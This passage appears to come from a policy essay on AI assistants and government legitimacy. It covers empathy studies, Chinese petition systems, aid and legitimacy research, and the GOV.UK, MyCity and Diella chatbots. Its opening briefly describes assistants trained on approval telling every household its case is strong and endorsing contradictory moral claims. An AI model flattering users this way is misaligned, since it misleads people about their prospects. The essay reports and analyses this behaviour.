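A council official who wants to help one family has to ask whether another family needs the flat more, whereas the assistants could tell all 100 households that they have a strong case. Each answer might be reasonable given what that household said, but at most 40 of the households can be right to expect a flat. *PARROT* similarly notes that the models in *ELEPHANT* often endorsed moral claims that could not all be true together.

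de Alencar (2025), in *AI Emotional Dependency and the Quiet Erosion of Democratic Life*, fears a wider effect. She argues that people who get used to AI companions that never contradict them may lose the ability to handle disagreement, which democracy requires. Her essay offers no data. The flats suggest a more modest worry, that a family which has only ever discussed its own case will find it hard to believe that somebody else's was stronger. An assistant could explain this to them frankly, although training on approval gives it little reason to.

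### Whether people feel heard by a machine

The ratings in the flats example assume that people value sympathy from a machine. In 2024, the best-known evidence suggested that they valued it mainly when they did not know where it came from. Yin, Jia and Wakslak, in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), asked people to describe a difficult situation and sent each of them a reply from either an AI system or an untrained person. They told participants which had written it, sometimes falsely. AI's replies made people feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. The two effects roughly cancelled each other out, according to a news release from USC (2024), the researchers' university.

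Later studies confirmed the penalty for the AI label. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote the replies, and people found them more empathetic when they were labelled as written by a human. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some participants would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot. This makes the council's six-week wait seem slightly less damaging, though these participants wanted sympathy rather than a benefit payment like the tenant's.

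Participants in those experiments could not choose the source of the replies. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose and told them truthfully whether a human or an AI had written each reply. In three of the four studies, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died, and each time picked a reply from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI". In the fourth, they described events from their own lives. Participants picked the human between 57% and 62% of the time, but they felt more heard by the AI replies.

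The size of that advantage depended on who wrote the human replies. On a seven-point scale, AI led by 0.84 points when the human replies came from student research assistants, but by only 0.21 when they came from crisis responders and other people whose replies had already earned high ratings. For participants' own experiences, the lead was 0.26. An overworked official writing a standard letter is probably more like the students than the crisis responders.

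When people can choose between an AI and a human, those who pick the AI may be those who already like it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people which partner they wanted and then assigned one at random. In two experiments, 944 people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either a chatbot or another participant. On the whole, the chatbot did better than the human only among people who had asked for a chatbot. An AI grader rated the chatbot's messages as equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted a chatbot, so the difference seems to lie in how people received the messages.

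This explains some of the disagreement between earlier studies, and it also helps the assistants in practice, because tenants aren't assigned one. Most people who take their council letters to an assistant want to use one, and people who want to use AI are the group that rates it most highly.

Contact also changes what people want. After the conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues had 981 people chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would discuss personal issues with AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would discuss them with a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Almost all of the change came from people who discussed personal topics or whatever they liked, rather than impersonal topics, so using assistants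 for facts may not lead people to confide in them. Most people still wanted a human at the end, and the study recorded stated preferences rather than whom they turned to.

*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) offers two reasons why AI does as well as it does. People worry less that a machine will think badly of them, and they expect so little empathy from it that it easily surpasses their expectations. In one of the studies, everyone talked to the same chatbot, but half believed it was a trained hotline worker. The chatbot exceeded expectations by more among those who knew it was a chatbot. The advantage from low expectations could shrink as people get used to AI.

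Neither reason gave AI much of an overall advantage when the human support came from real people. Participants supported by AI were less afraid of being judged than those supported by a person (1.39 against 1.74 on a five-point scale), but they ended up no less stressed or anxious. In another study, people rated AI and human support as about equally effective. A tenant explaining her savings to an official who can stop her benefit has more reason to fear judgment than these participants did, so the effect may be stronger for her. None of these experiments included anyone with power over the participants, which limits what we can infer from them about councils.

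### AI-written replies from politicians

Politicians could use the same technology to answer their own mail. In 2023, Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch ran two experiments on this, which The GovLab describes. In the first, participants read several replies from a legislator and said whether they could trust the legislator. AI wrote one reply alone and another under close human oversight, and a person wrote a third with AI's help. Participants also saw either an ordinary human reply or a boilerplate one, and some knew that AI had been involved. The AI replies earned more trust than the boilerplate, especially those with more human involvement. This is encouraging for busy offices, but boilerplate is a weak standard of comparison.

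Human involvement also takes time. When Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) tested AI tools for drafting legislators' replies, writers who received suggestions one sentence at a time felt more in control than those who received whole drafts, but they took longer and were less satisfied. The letters that save the most labour are therefore those with the least human input.

Research outside legislative mail gives politicians more reason to hesitate. In 13 experiments reviewed in *LLM or Human?* (2026), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that others trust people and organisations less when they disclose using AI, because they seem less legitimate. Having a person share the work may not prevent this. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice that they believed came from a human, from AI or from both together.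 They found the joint advice no more empathetic than the AI advice, and both less empathetic than the human advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports, from three studies with over 7,600 people, that Americans also generally dislike AI in election campaigns.

An assistant escapes most of this penalty because its users know they are dealing with AI. Someone who writes to her representative wants the representative's attention, and an AI-written reply suggests that she did not get it. Politicians may have the same problem with their constituents. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment in which researchers sent state legislators letters written by humans and by AI, and the legislators found the AI letters almost as credible. If AI drafts both the letter and the reply, a constituent could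 feel heard even though nobody in the office has taken in the letter. The GovLab makes the related point that better replies may change how people see politicians without changing how politicians respond to their concerns.

### Answering people and changing what happens to them

Assistants can now carry out tasks for the tenant as well as console her, whereas early chatbots could only talk. With her permission, an assistant can fill in the appeal form, attach her mother's bank statements, submit everything before the deadline and send a reminder if the council does not reply. Consolation alone would not improve her finances, but if the appeal wins her £80 a week, she is £4,160 a year better off, and she might never have managed the appeal alone.

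How much an assistant can change depends on the obstacle. The tenant's problem is paperwork, since the rules may already entitle her to the benefit and the council is missing a piece of information. A hundred tenants like her could all succeed, because paying one does not take the benefit away from another. The families who were refused a flat face a housing shortage, which better paperwork cannot fix. A claimant whose savings really are over the limit needs a change to the rule, which only politicians can make.

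An official or a tribunal still has to accept the tenant's form, but the tenant sees the assistant do the work and the council concede, so she may thank the assistant for money that the council paid.

Sympathy might help people act. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) reports two studies in which general-purpose AI models replied to people who had suffered verbal harassment. The replies made them feel heard and more confident that they could cope, and the paper argues that people who feel this way are better able to respond and take constructive action. If the same is true of disputes with a council, a sympathetic assistant would make the tenant more likely to appeal. The studies measured people's confidence, though, and to appeal, the tenant would also need bank statements and several weeks of patience.

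## Responsive bodies that nobody elected: evidence from before AI

For decades, foreign aid agencies, charities and officials in one-party states have responded to people who cannot remove the people in charge, as AI assistants do now. Researchers have studied how well these bodies respond and, less often, what happens to people's opinion of the state.

### Letters to Chinese mayors

Higher political authorities, not voters, appoint and promote China's mayors. Yet almost every prefecture, a unit averaging nearly four million residents, has a website where people can write to the mayor's office. For *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, Distelhorst and Hou (2017) sent these offices 1,225 letters in 2012 and 2013 from invented citizens asking about poverty relief, the minimum wage, business taxes or starting a company. Of these letters, 532 (43%) got a reply that gave useful information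 or said whom to contact. Letters from supposed migrant workers did as well as those from supposed recent graduates.

Similar tests in democracies produced response rates from 14% to 78%. American election officials had the highest rate, on a question about voter identification. The rate was 42% for American state legislators, who were asked about unemployment, and 33% for Italian local bureaucrats. The tests asked different questions, and Distelhorst and Hou warn against ranking the results because a Chinese prefecture has a large bureaucracy while a state legislator has a few staff.

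Köhler, Matsusaka and Wu (2023), in *Street-level responsiveness of city governments in China, Germany, and the United States*, dealt with the second problem by asking the mayor's office in more than 6,000 cities for the same thing, help with opening a factory. Chinese cities answered 36.0% of the letters, German cities 37.4% and American cities 22.9%. The American figure is inflated because the researchers wrote again to any American office that had not replied within a week, by which time only 15.8% had answered.

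In Germany and the United States, offices in places where more people vote did not reply more often, although they should have if elections made the difference. Offices in both countries did favour citizens over foreigners, by 10.8 and 16.5 percentage points respectively. An interest in votes could explain this, but Köhler and colleagues think the staff's personal attitudes are a likelier explanation. The point Manin and colleagues make about elections therefore has a limit, because a council leader may choose policies with the next election in mind while the person who opens the council's mail may not think about it.

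### Whom the officials were afraid of

We cannot tell from a reply rate why officials reply. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) studied the reason by varying one sentence of a letter. They posted the letter on the websites of 2,103 Chinese counties as a request from a man who had lost his job, had a sick mother and a son at school, and could not get the basic welfare payment. Some letters added that his neighbours had the same trouble and might work out what to do together. Others added that he would have to report the problem to higher officials, and others that he was a loyal, long-standing party member.

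| Sentence added to the letter | Any reply | Reply that anyone could read online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 21% |
| Neighbours might act together | 42% | 32% |
| He would report it to higher officials | 40% | 26% |
| He was a loyal party member | 36% | 25% |

Both threats raised the reply rate, while the effect of party loyalty was too small to distinguish from chance. The last column suggests that officials handled the threats differently. A public answer could reach all the families who seemed ready to act, while a private answer to the man who threatened to appeal to their superiors kept the bad news from spreading.

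Chen and colleagues find that these officials responded to pressure from below as well as from above, but leave open how the two are connected. County officials may fear a protest because their superiors would hear of it, or because it would disrupt their work and, if they are corrupt, their income.

Other evidence does suggest that officials respond to pressure from their superiors. In the study by Köhler and colleagues, Chinese cities replied about four percentage points more often in the weeks before a national congress around which mayors' promotions are decided. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *How institutionalized feedback works*, analysed 238,835 messages on a national petition site and 793,119 on one in Wuhan. Replies to complaints were more concrete than replies to other messages, even though the complaints posed no direct threat to the government. The researchers attribute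 this partly to officials' fear of punishment for mishandling a complaint and partly to their superiors' desire to hear bad news.

That appetite is central to Distelhorst and Hou's explanation. Rulers without a free press or real elections struggle to learn what is going wrong. They can find out from letters, but people stop writing if nobody answers, so the state has to keep its replies good enough that writing seems worthwhile. Consistent with this, reply rates were higher in prefectures with more strikes and more modern economies. Richer local governments did not have higher reply rates after controlling for those two factors.

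Bruce Dickson, whose book *The Party and the People* (2021) describes how the Chinese Communist Party both represses and responds to the public, calls this arrangement "responsiveness without accountability". In Bovens's terms, though, local officials do face a forum other than the public, which can question them and end their careers. The Chinese cases therefore show that a body can respond to people who cannot vote it out, but not that it would keep responding if it had nobody to fear. The maker of an AI assistant also has reasons to please people, mainly that customers can leave, but those reasons are weaker for a user who pays nothing or has no alternative.

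### What happens when the boss does the marking

Beijing has taken this arrangement further than most cities. Its 12345 hotline takes complaints at any hour about anything from rubbish to heating, and sends them to the responsible office with a deadline. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025) reports 24.195 million requests in 2024 and a resolution rate of 96.7%. Officials' careers depend on such figures, so the figures need checking against other evidence.

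*Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system* (Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer, 2024) draws on interviews with 42 people, mostly officials. Every month, Beijing's party secretary names the ten best and ten worst of 343 streets and towns. After one bad ranking, a local party secretary had to explain himself in six interviews within a week. The score depends on speed, resolution and the caller's satisfaction, but for pandemic-related requests, speed counted for 40% and satisfaction for only 20%.

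The study is not fully independent, since the city commissioned the interviews and one of its authors works at the Central Party School, but it is still fairly critical. It describes "responsibility without accountability", in which frontline staff take the blame while the central government answers to nobody. The hotline can get a rubbish heap cleared within a day. But officials class a call as "unreasonable" if it conflicts with policy, such as an objection to a demolition. They must still investigate the call and write a report, though they cannot change the policy.

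Li, Zeng and Liu (2026), in *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response*, are more admiring of the hotline. They compare two incidents. In 2017, a resident called for two weeks about a blocked drain and got help only when the complaint spread on social media. In 2020, a team dealt with a sewage leak in half a day. In their account, the hotline works because complaints give superiors an easy way to watch their staff. They also write that public confidence "visibly improved", but two incidents cannot establish that.

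*Mechanical Responsiveness* (Hu, Gong and Zhao, 2025) gives the clearest account of how this pressure affects the answers people receive. The study examined 861 online petitions in one district of a large Chinese city and drew on interviews with 28 petition officials and 22 petitioners, among others. The petition office completed 91% of its cases but resolved only 32.4% of complaints about the environment, the most common kind. An official explained that completing a case usually means telling the petitioner the outcome, whatever it is. Residents who wanted a chemical plant removed because of its fumes got a reply about a suspended housing project.

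Officials had little reason to do better. They had seven days to reply, and faced discipline for missing the deadline but not for giving a useless reply. One young official helped settle a dispute over unpaid wages, but a worker who wanted his money sooner complained about her. Her superiors reprimanded her, and she concluded that she should be "cold and neutral" with petitioners in future.

Whether a complaint gets more than a polite reply depends largely on cost. *Online Political Participation in China* (2019) finds that local governments weigh the pressure a complaint creates against the expense of resolving it. *Social media and policy change* (Langer, Wang and Duckett, 2025) finds that during the first four months of the pandemic, the government sometimes changed policy when an issue dominated social media, but mainly when the change was cheap, narrow and in line with its existing priorities.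 There is also evidence of more substantial responses. *Policy responsiveness and its administrative organisation in China* (Liu, Araral and Wu) matches online petitions with public spending and concludes that governments do act on what people ask for, especially on the environment. This is hard to square with the 32.4% in the district Hu and colleagues studied, although a government can spend more on a problem and still leave most individual complaints unsettled.

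### Whether the answers won support

A response to a request may please the person who made it without impressing anyone else. Chen and colleagues cite research by Lily Tsai suggesting that villagers in China become more supportive of the regime when it responds well to their requests. The best evidence on onlookers points the other way. Early in the pandemic, the Chinese government let people request medical help on Weibo, a social media site. In *Authoritarian responsiveness and political attitudes during COVID-19*, Wei, Yao and Zhang (2023) showed some of these requests to participants in an experiment. Seeing them did not improve participants' ratings of the government's effectiveness, and sometimes lowered them. Among more than 10,000 real posts about the people seeking help, criticism far outweighed praise.

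Wei and colleagues suggest that the requests drew attention to failures people might not otherwise have noticed. A council that published every complaint alongside its reply could therefore end up looking worse than one that published nothing. But a conversation with an AI assistant is private, so the tenant sees her own problem and a helpful answer, but not the thousands of other people asking the same thing.

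Hu and colleagues predict that people will lose faith in online petitions if the replies stay hollow. Their only behavioural evidence is that more petitioners in the district were skipping the local office and complaining to a higher one, even though the response rate had gone up. Those petitioners had given up on the local office but evidently still thought someone higher up might listen. In Easton's terms, they had withdrawn specific support but kept at least some diffuse support.

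### Charities, donors and the state

In the Chinese cases, the body that responds to people also governs them. The transfer argument concerns a helper separate from the state, so charities and foreign donors are a closer match. They could plausibly weaken the state, because if people pay taxes and obey officials partly in return for services, a charity-run clinic gives them less reason to do either.

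Audrey Sacks (2012) tested this in a World Bank paper, *Can Donors and Non-State Actors Undermine Citizens' Legitimating Beliefs?* The paper uses the Afrobarometer, a series of opinion surveys in African countries, to measure whether people think the courts, the police and the tax authorities have the right to make them comply. This is unusually close to measuring perceived legitimacy. Help from donors and other outsiders was associated with more willingness to defer to the state. One possible reason is that people give their government credit for bringing the help in. But donors may also prefer to work where the state already functions better, and the two explanations are hard to separate with survey data.

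Experiments have tested whether foreign aid weakens a government's legitimacy. In *Foreign Aid and Government Legitimacy*, Simone Dietrich and Matthew Winters (2015) told some participants in India that a health project had American funding and found little sign that this hurt the government's legitimacy. With Minhaj Mahmud, they ran a similar experiment in a nationwide survey in Bangladesh, published in 2018 as *Foreign Aid, Foreign Policy, and Domestic Government Legitimacy*. Learning that the United States had paid for a project slightly improved people's view of the United States and also raised their confidence in local authorities. Robert Blair and Philip Roessler (2021) tested for harm more thoroughly in *Foreign Aid and State Legitimacy*, which combines surveys, experiments and games played for money in Liberia with data from six African countries. They focused on people's willingness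 to pay tax, which neither American nor Chinese aid seemed to reduce. If anything, the effect was positive.

Jennifer Brass (2016) offers an explanation in *Allies or Adversaries*, a book about non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in Kenya. From surveys and interviews with officials, NGO workers and citizens, she found that NGOs and the government increasingly planned and delivered services together, until the boundary between them was unclear. People who dealt with NGOs did not generally think worse of the government for it, and there was no obvious rival to which they could transfer their loyalty.

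### Credit that goes to the wrong place

People who receive a service often don't know who provided it. They guess, usually picking whoever they can see, and adjust their opinion of that person or body. As a result, a government can gain standing from work that somebody else did.

In *Does Development Aid Undermine Political Accountability?*, Raymond Guiteras and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak (2015) studied a sanitation programme that covered about 100 villages in Bangladesh and decided at random who got what. Where the local leader's role was unclear, villagers gave the leader credit for the programme, and leaders began spending more time in the villages that had benefited. Where subsidies were allocated by public lottery, so that everyone could see the result was luck, winners gave the leader no more credit than losers did. When the researchers later told some of the first group where the programme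 had really come from, the extra credit disappeared.

Voters can make the same mistake at the ballot box. In *Foreign Aid and Undeserved Credit Claiming* (2017), Cesi Cruz and Christina Schneider studied a World Bank-funded programme in the Philippines. Mayors had no say in which towns received it, but mayors of towns that did were more likely to win re-election.

A charity's work can raise or lower a government's rating, depending on how many people think the government did it. Suppose a charity builds a clinic for 100 people. Those who think the government built it rate the government one point higher. Those who know better rate it half a point lower, because they wonder why the government didn't build one. If 60 people credit the government, its average rating rises by 0.4 points. If only 20 do, it falls by 0.2. These numbers are invented, and the fall depends on the half-point penalty,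 which the experiments in India and Bangladesh suggest is close to zero in reality. If so, the government gains when people wrongly credit it and loses almost nothing when they know who built the clinic.

Sometimes the government deserves at least part of the credit. In Afghanistan, foreign donors paid for the National Solidarity Programme and NGOs helped to carry it out, but a government ministry ran it. In an experiment across 500 villages, Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov compared those with the programme to those without it (*Winning Hearts and Minds through Development*, 2012). The programme improved attitudes to the government in most places, but not in the east, where insurgents were coming across the border from Pakistan.

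### When helpers do weaken the state

Damage seems most likely when people knowingly rely on someone else for what they expect the state to do. For *The Origins of Voluntary Compliance*, Cristina Bodea and Adrienne LeBas (2016) surveyed city dwellers in Nigeria. People who had good experiences of public services were more supportive of paying tax, while those who relied on their own communities for such services were less supportive. This is a correlation, and some communities may have organised their own services because they already distrusted the government. Still, the transfer argument depends on findings like this one, which concerns an obligation to the state rather than a passing opinion.

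A helper can also weaken the state without first changing anyone's opinion of it. *Aid Crowd-Out*, by Erika Deserranno, Aisha Nansamba and Nancy Qian (2020), reports that an NGO entering villages in Uganda hired health workers away from the government. Villages that had depended on a government worker ended up with less care, and more infants died. People there would have had good reason to think less of the public health service, even if they didn't think highly of the NGO.

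The provider's political ambitions also matter. Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood ran clinics and stood for election. In *From Medicine to Mobilization*, Steven Brooke (2017) reports a survey experiment with 2,483 Egyptians, some of whom received factual information about the Brotherhood's medical work. Those who received it became more willing to consider voting for the Brotherhood, and they seem to have inferred the character of its candidates from the clinics. The Brotherhood could turn gratitude into power because it was seeking office, unlike a charity that only wants to vaccinate children.

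The most direct evidence of a trade-off comes from rural Pakistan, where state courts and informal village councils both settle disputes. For *Trust in State and Nonstate Actors* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Ali Cheema, Asim Khwaja and James Robinson told some villagers, truthfully, that state courts had become faster. These villagers said they were more likely to use the courts, and they entrusted more money to the state in games with real stakes. They also became less likely to say they would use the councils, gave them less money and thought less well of them, although nobody had told them anything bad about the councils.

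So perceived legitimacy can behave like a fixed sum, at least between rivals for the same job. The Pakistani result is encouraging for public institutions, because the state gained by fixing its delays. The transfer argument would need the reverse effect, in which faster village councils lower the courts' standing, but the experiment did not test for it.

### How far the comparison reaches

The tenant's assistant resembles an aid agency in some ways, but the biggest difference is that the tenant can see who provides it. An NGO in Kenya may work from a government clinic, so patients thank the government. The assistant has its maker's name on the screen, and the tenant knows that the council did not provide it. The council is unlikely to get the misplaced credit that helped the Bangladeshi leaders, unless it offers the assistant itself. Any misplaced credit is more likely to go to the assistant.

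Unlike a water pump, an assistant also talks about the state. When the tenant pastes in her letter, it may tell her that the council got the law wrong. Aid agencies that need a government's permission to operate tend to be more careful about criticising it. Fair criticism of officials would help the tenant, but it could affect her view of the council far more than the name of a clinic's funder did in the Indian experiment. The aid experiments did not test that kind of influence. They mostly gave people one piece of information about one project, whereas she may consult the assistant every day about anything from her rent to her mother's medicine.

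However, an assistant does not ordinarily claim any right to decide her case. In that respect it is like the vaccination charity rather than the Brotherhood or the village councils, and outside helpers like this have rarely done much damage to the state's legitimacy. The Pakistani evidence would become more relevant if she and her landlord agreed to let an assistant settle a dispute over the deposit instead of going to court. The assistant would then be doing the court's job, and a slow court could lose legitimacy as a result.

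## Government chatbots and who gets the credit or blame

When a council runs its own chatbot, tenants see its name on the screen, so it may earn credit for good answers that would otherwise go to a private assistant. It also has to answer for the chatbot's mistakes. New York City, the United Kingdom and Albania have all put AI between officials and the public since 2023, with very different results.

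### One question, from the screen to the council

Suppose the tenant tries GOV.UK Chat, which the British government officially launched in its GOV.UK phone app in May 2026. She asks whether money she is holding for her mother counts as savings for housing benefit. The system filters out any personal details she has typed, searches about 80,000 pages of official guidance for relevant passages, and uses a language model to write an answer with links to those pages. If her question is ambiguous, it may ask her what she means. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that answers took 10.7 seconds on average in tests.

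The chatbot's answer may explain the general rule to the tenant, but it cannot settle her case. According to the launch announcement, Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the chatbot "does not attempt to provide advice". Some people in the tests wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their records. Government Digital Service, which builds the government's shared websites and apps, hopes eventually to transfer such users to the right department within the same conversation. This was not possible at launch, so the tenant would get links and have to contact the council herself.

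Some readers of these announcements needed that kind of help. In the comments, one asked for help linking an electronic visa to an online account, and another asked how to get a letter about a payment for their children. A member of staff asked the second reader which service the request concerned so that the team could suggest a contact. Both readers wanted someone to look at their case, so a clearer explanation of the rules would not have been enough.

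If the answer is wrong, it is unclear who is responsible. The department that wrote the guidance may have left out a condition. The search may have found the wrong page, or the model may have dropped an important sentence. The tenant may have described the money badly. These mistakes look the same on her phone but involve different parties, including the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models write the answers, and Amazon, whose platform runs the models. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires an identifiable actor, and the tenant would struggle to name one.

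She might also be held responsible herself. GOV.UK Chat tells users when to check the original guidance, so the council could reply that she should have done so. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by LITRG, a British group that helps people on low incomes with tax, reminds readers that they remain responsible for following the tax rules, whatever the chatbot told them. It advises them to take screenshots of the answers.

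### GOV.UK Chat: careful and mostly right

More than 10,000 people asked GOV.UK Chat a total of about 26,000 questions in two pilots, and another 7,800 people used it in the weeks after its release in March 2026. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported in May that the app had 563,000 registered users. The 7,800 are a little over 1% of that number, but the government had not yet advertised the chatbot and users had to opt in.

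The Government Digital Service reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%, and that it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% holds for everything it answers, out of 100 in-scope questions, 12 get no answer, about 9 get a flawed one and 79 get a good one. The flawed answers are often incomplete rather than false.

There is less evidence on satisfaction. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied with it. But the app pilot produced only 45 survey responses, so these percentages probably represent 33 and 29 people.

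LITRG's own test, in May 2026, suggested lower accuracy on tax, though with far fewer questions. The chatbot answered a question about bank interest well, but said that nobody would owe capital gains tax on a house given to a sister, when the giver might owe a good deal. Someone with a £33,000 pension asked about repaying a winter heating payment, and the chatbot began with a confident no. That is right only if the person's other income does not take the total over £35,000. The answer mentioned this condition further down, and LITRG worries that people will stop reading after the first line.

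GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, according to the Government Digital Service. The tenant might still get more help from a consumer assistant, which would read her letter, ask about her mother and draft the appeal. GOV.UK Chat asks her not to share personal information and will not advise her. The underlying technology does not explain this difference, because Anthropic also offers Claude directly to the public as an assistant.

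A government has to answer for its chatbot's mistakes, so it has good reason to make the chatbot cautious. A cautious chatbot tells people less, so accountability can make it less responsive, whereas in theories of democracy accountability pushes governments to respond to people.

The caution may ease. In August 2026, Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the tool "experimental". Under the plans in Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app*, it should become more conversational and guide people to fuller answers by March 2027, with a design that would allow it to do more on their behalf later. Automated checks already look for problems in live use and flag them for human review (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026), so the government has a way to find bad answers without relying on users to notice them.

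### MyCity: a bad chatbot and two mayors

New York's MyCity chatbot failed in a way that makes governments cautious. Mayor Eric Adams's administration released it in autumn 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that when its reporters tested the chatbot in 2024 with THE CITY, a local newsroom, it said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. All of this is illegal in New York. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

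City officials knew the risk of a chatbot giving wrong answers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, telling a panel, "That can't happen to government," in reference to an airline that was sued after its chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer.

The city kept the chatbot running anyway, and Adams promised to fix it. Officials improved some answers and added a warning not to treat them as legal or professional advice. In March 2025 they expanded it from business rules to general city services. That December, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it was still inconsistent and in its test phase. The agency in charge disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations.

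The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026, and the city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after the first press reports. Mamdani, who blamed Adams, had raised the chatbot while explaining a $12 billion budget gap, though he said it cost only half a million dollars. It was a small part of the MyCity portal, on which the city had spent more than $100 million through about 50 vendors. Few people could name any of those vendors, but the chatbot's failures were visible to everyone.

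So several forums worked, though slowly. Reporters tested the chatbot, an auditor examined it, and a new mayor with an obvious motive for criticising the last one shut it down. If a private assistant had given business owners the same answers, reporters might have tested it too, but the city's auditor would not have examined it and the mayor could not have shut it down.

None of this shows whether New Yorkers came to think less of their city. City agencies still use AI, and City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that the new administration is expanding some uses, such as sensors that analyse traffic. A city law required a new office to assess these tools and handle public complaints about them. The office was due by June 2026, but in July there was no sign that it had been set up.

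### Diella: a title without the decisions

Albania went much further than either in giving an AI system the appearance of authority. Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would oversee public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports Rama's promise that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. The article also notes that the presidential decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, so an elected politician still has to answer for what it does.

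Ministers in a parliamentary system normally have to face questions from parliament. When Rama presented Diella there, opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Even in a calmer session, members could hardly have held Diella to account, because although it can produce answers, it has no career or reputation to lose.

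There is also little to hold Diella accountable for yet. In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described it as technically still a chatbot, and an IT expert saw no public evidence that it had begun making decisions independently. Later that year, in a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building its new procurement system. Diella would gather companies' documents from more than 40 public registers and supervise steps such as drafting specifications and assessing bids. The agency's summary adds that people would still make the decisions.

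The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that the economy minister was aiming to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn. Rama has announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work beside Diella, according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. By August 2026, they had charged the agency's director and deputy director, though nobody had yet been indicted. IntelliNews, summarising an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

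That distinction may not protect Diella's reputation. Mark Marku, a media scholar whom Shehu interviewed, argues that allegations against the agency inevitably damage the credibility of a system it manages. A year after Diella took office, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color (2026) ran the headline *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* ("Corruption scandal splashes Diella, the minister created with AI"). According to the transfer argument, AI gains standing while institutions lose it, but in Albania suspicion of the institution seems to have spread to the AI. *The Digital Gorilla* would predict much the same, since it holds that AI borrows its legitimacy from the institutions behind it.

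Some of the attention has gone to Anila Bisha, an actor who had licensed her face and voice for the original chatbot. She learned from television that they were now being used for a minister. She says people address her in public as "Minister Diella", and that she sometimes worried about what her double would say in parliament. She is suing for €1 million, and the government rejects her claim.

### An experiment on tax, welfare and bail

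Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how AI changes people's view of the government that uses it, though they studied AI that processes cases rather than chatbots that answer questions. They registered their predictions and methods in advance. They recruited 1,201 people in the UK from an online panel, balanced by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198.

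Each participant read three descriptions of how the government might work, one each about tax returns, welfare benefits and bail. Each came in one of five versions, chosen at random. In the first welfare version, officials check every application by hand, usually take four to six weeks and sometimes make mistakes. In the second, an AI system often approves simple applications within 24 hours, applies the rules consistently and saves money.

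Each of the other three versions repeated the second and added one problem. In one, the agency has laid off so many officials that those who remain can barely correct the AI, let alone replace it, which the researchers call dependency. Another adds a problem of contestability, because the AI also handles the first stage of an appeal and few people have the time or money to reach a human. The last adds a problem of assessability, because the developer keeps the criteria secret and applicants get only generic reasons for a refusal.

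After each description, participants rated their trust in the government and their sense that they and the country were losing control over important decisions. Both scales ran from 1 to 7.

| What participants read | Trust in government | Sense of losing control | Trust, welfare version only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 | 2.97 |
| AI does it faster and more cheaply | 3.71 | 4.50 | 3.64 |
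| The same, but the state cannot do without the AI | 2.70 | 5.43 | 2.73 |
| The same, but people can hardly challenge it | 2.76 | 5.36 | 2.77 |
| The same, but nobody can see how it decides | 2.66 | 5.43 | 2.57 |

Efficient AI raised trust by half a point, but it also made people feel that they had less control. When the description also included one of the problems, trust fell below its level for the slow officials, and the sense of losing control rose by more than a point, even though the text still described the benefits.

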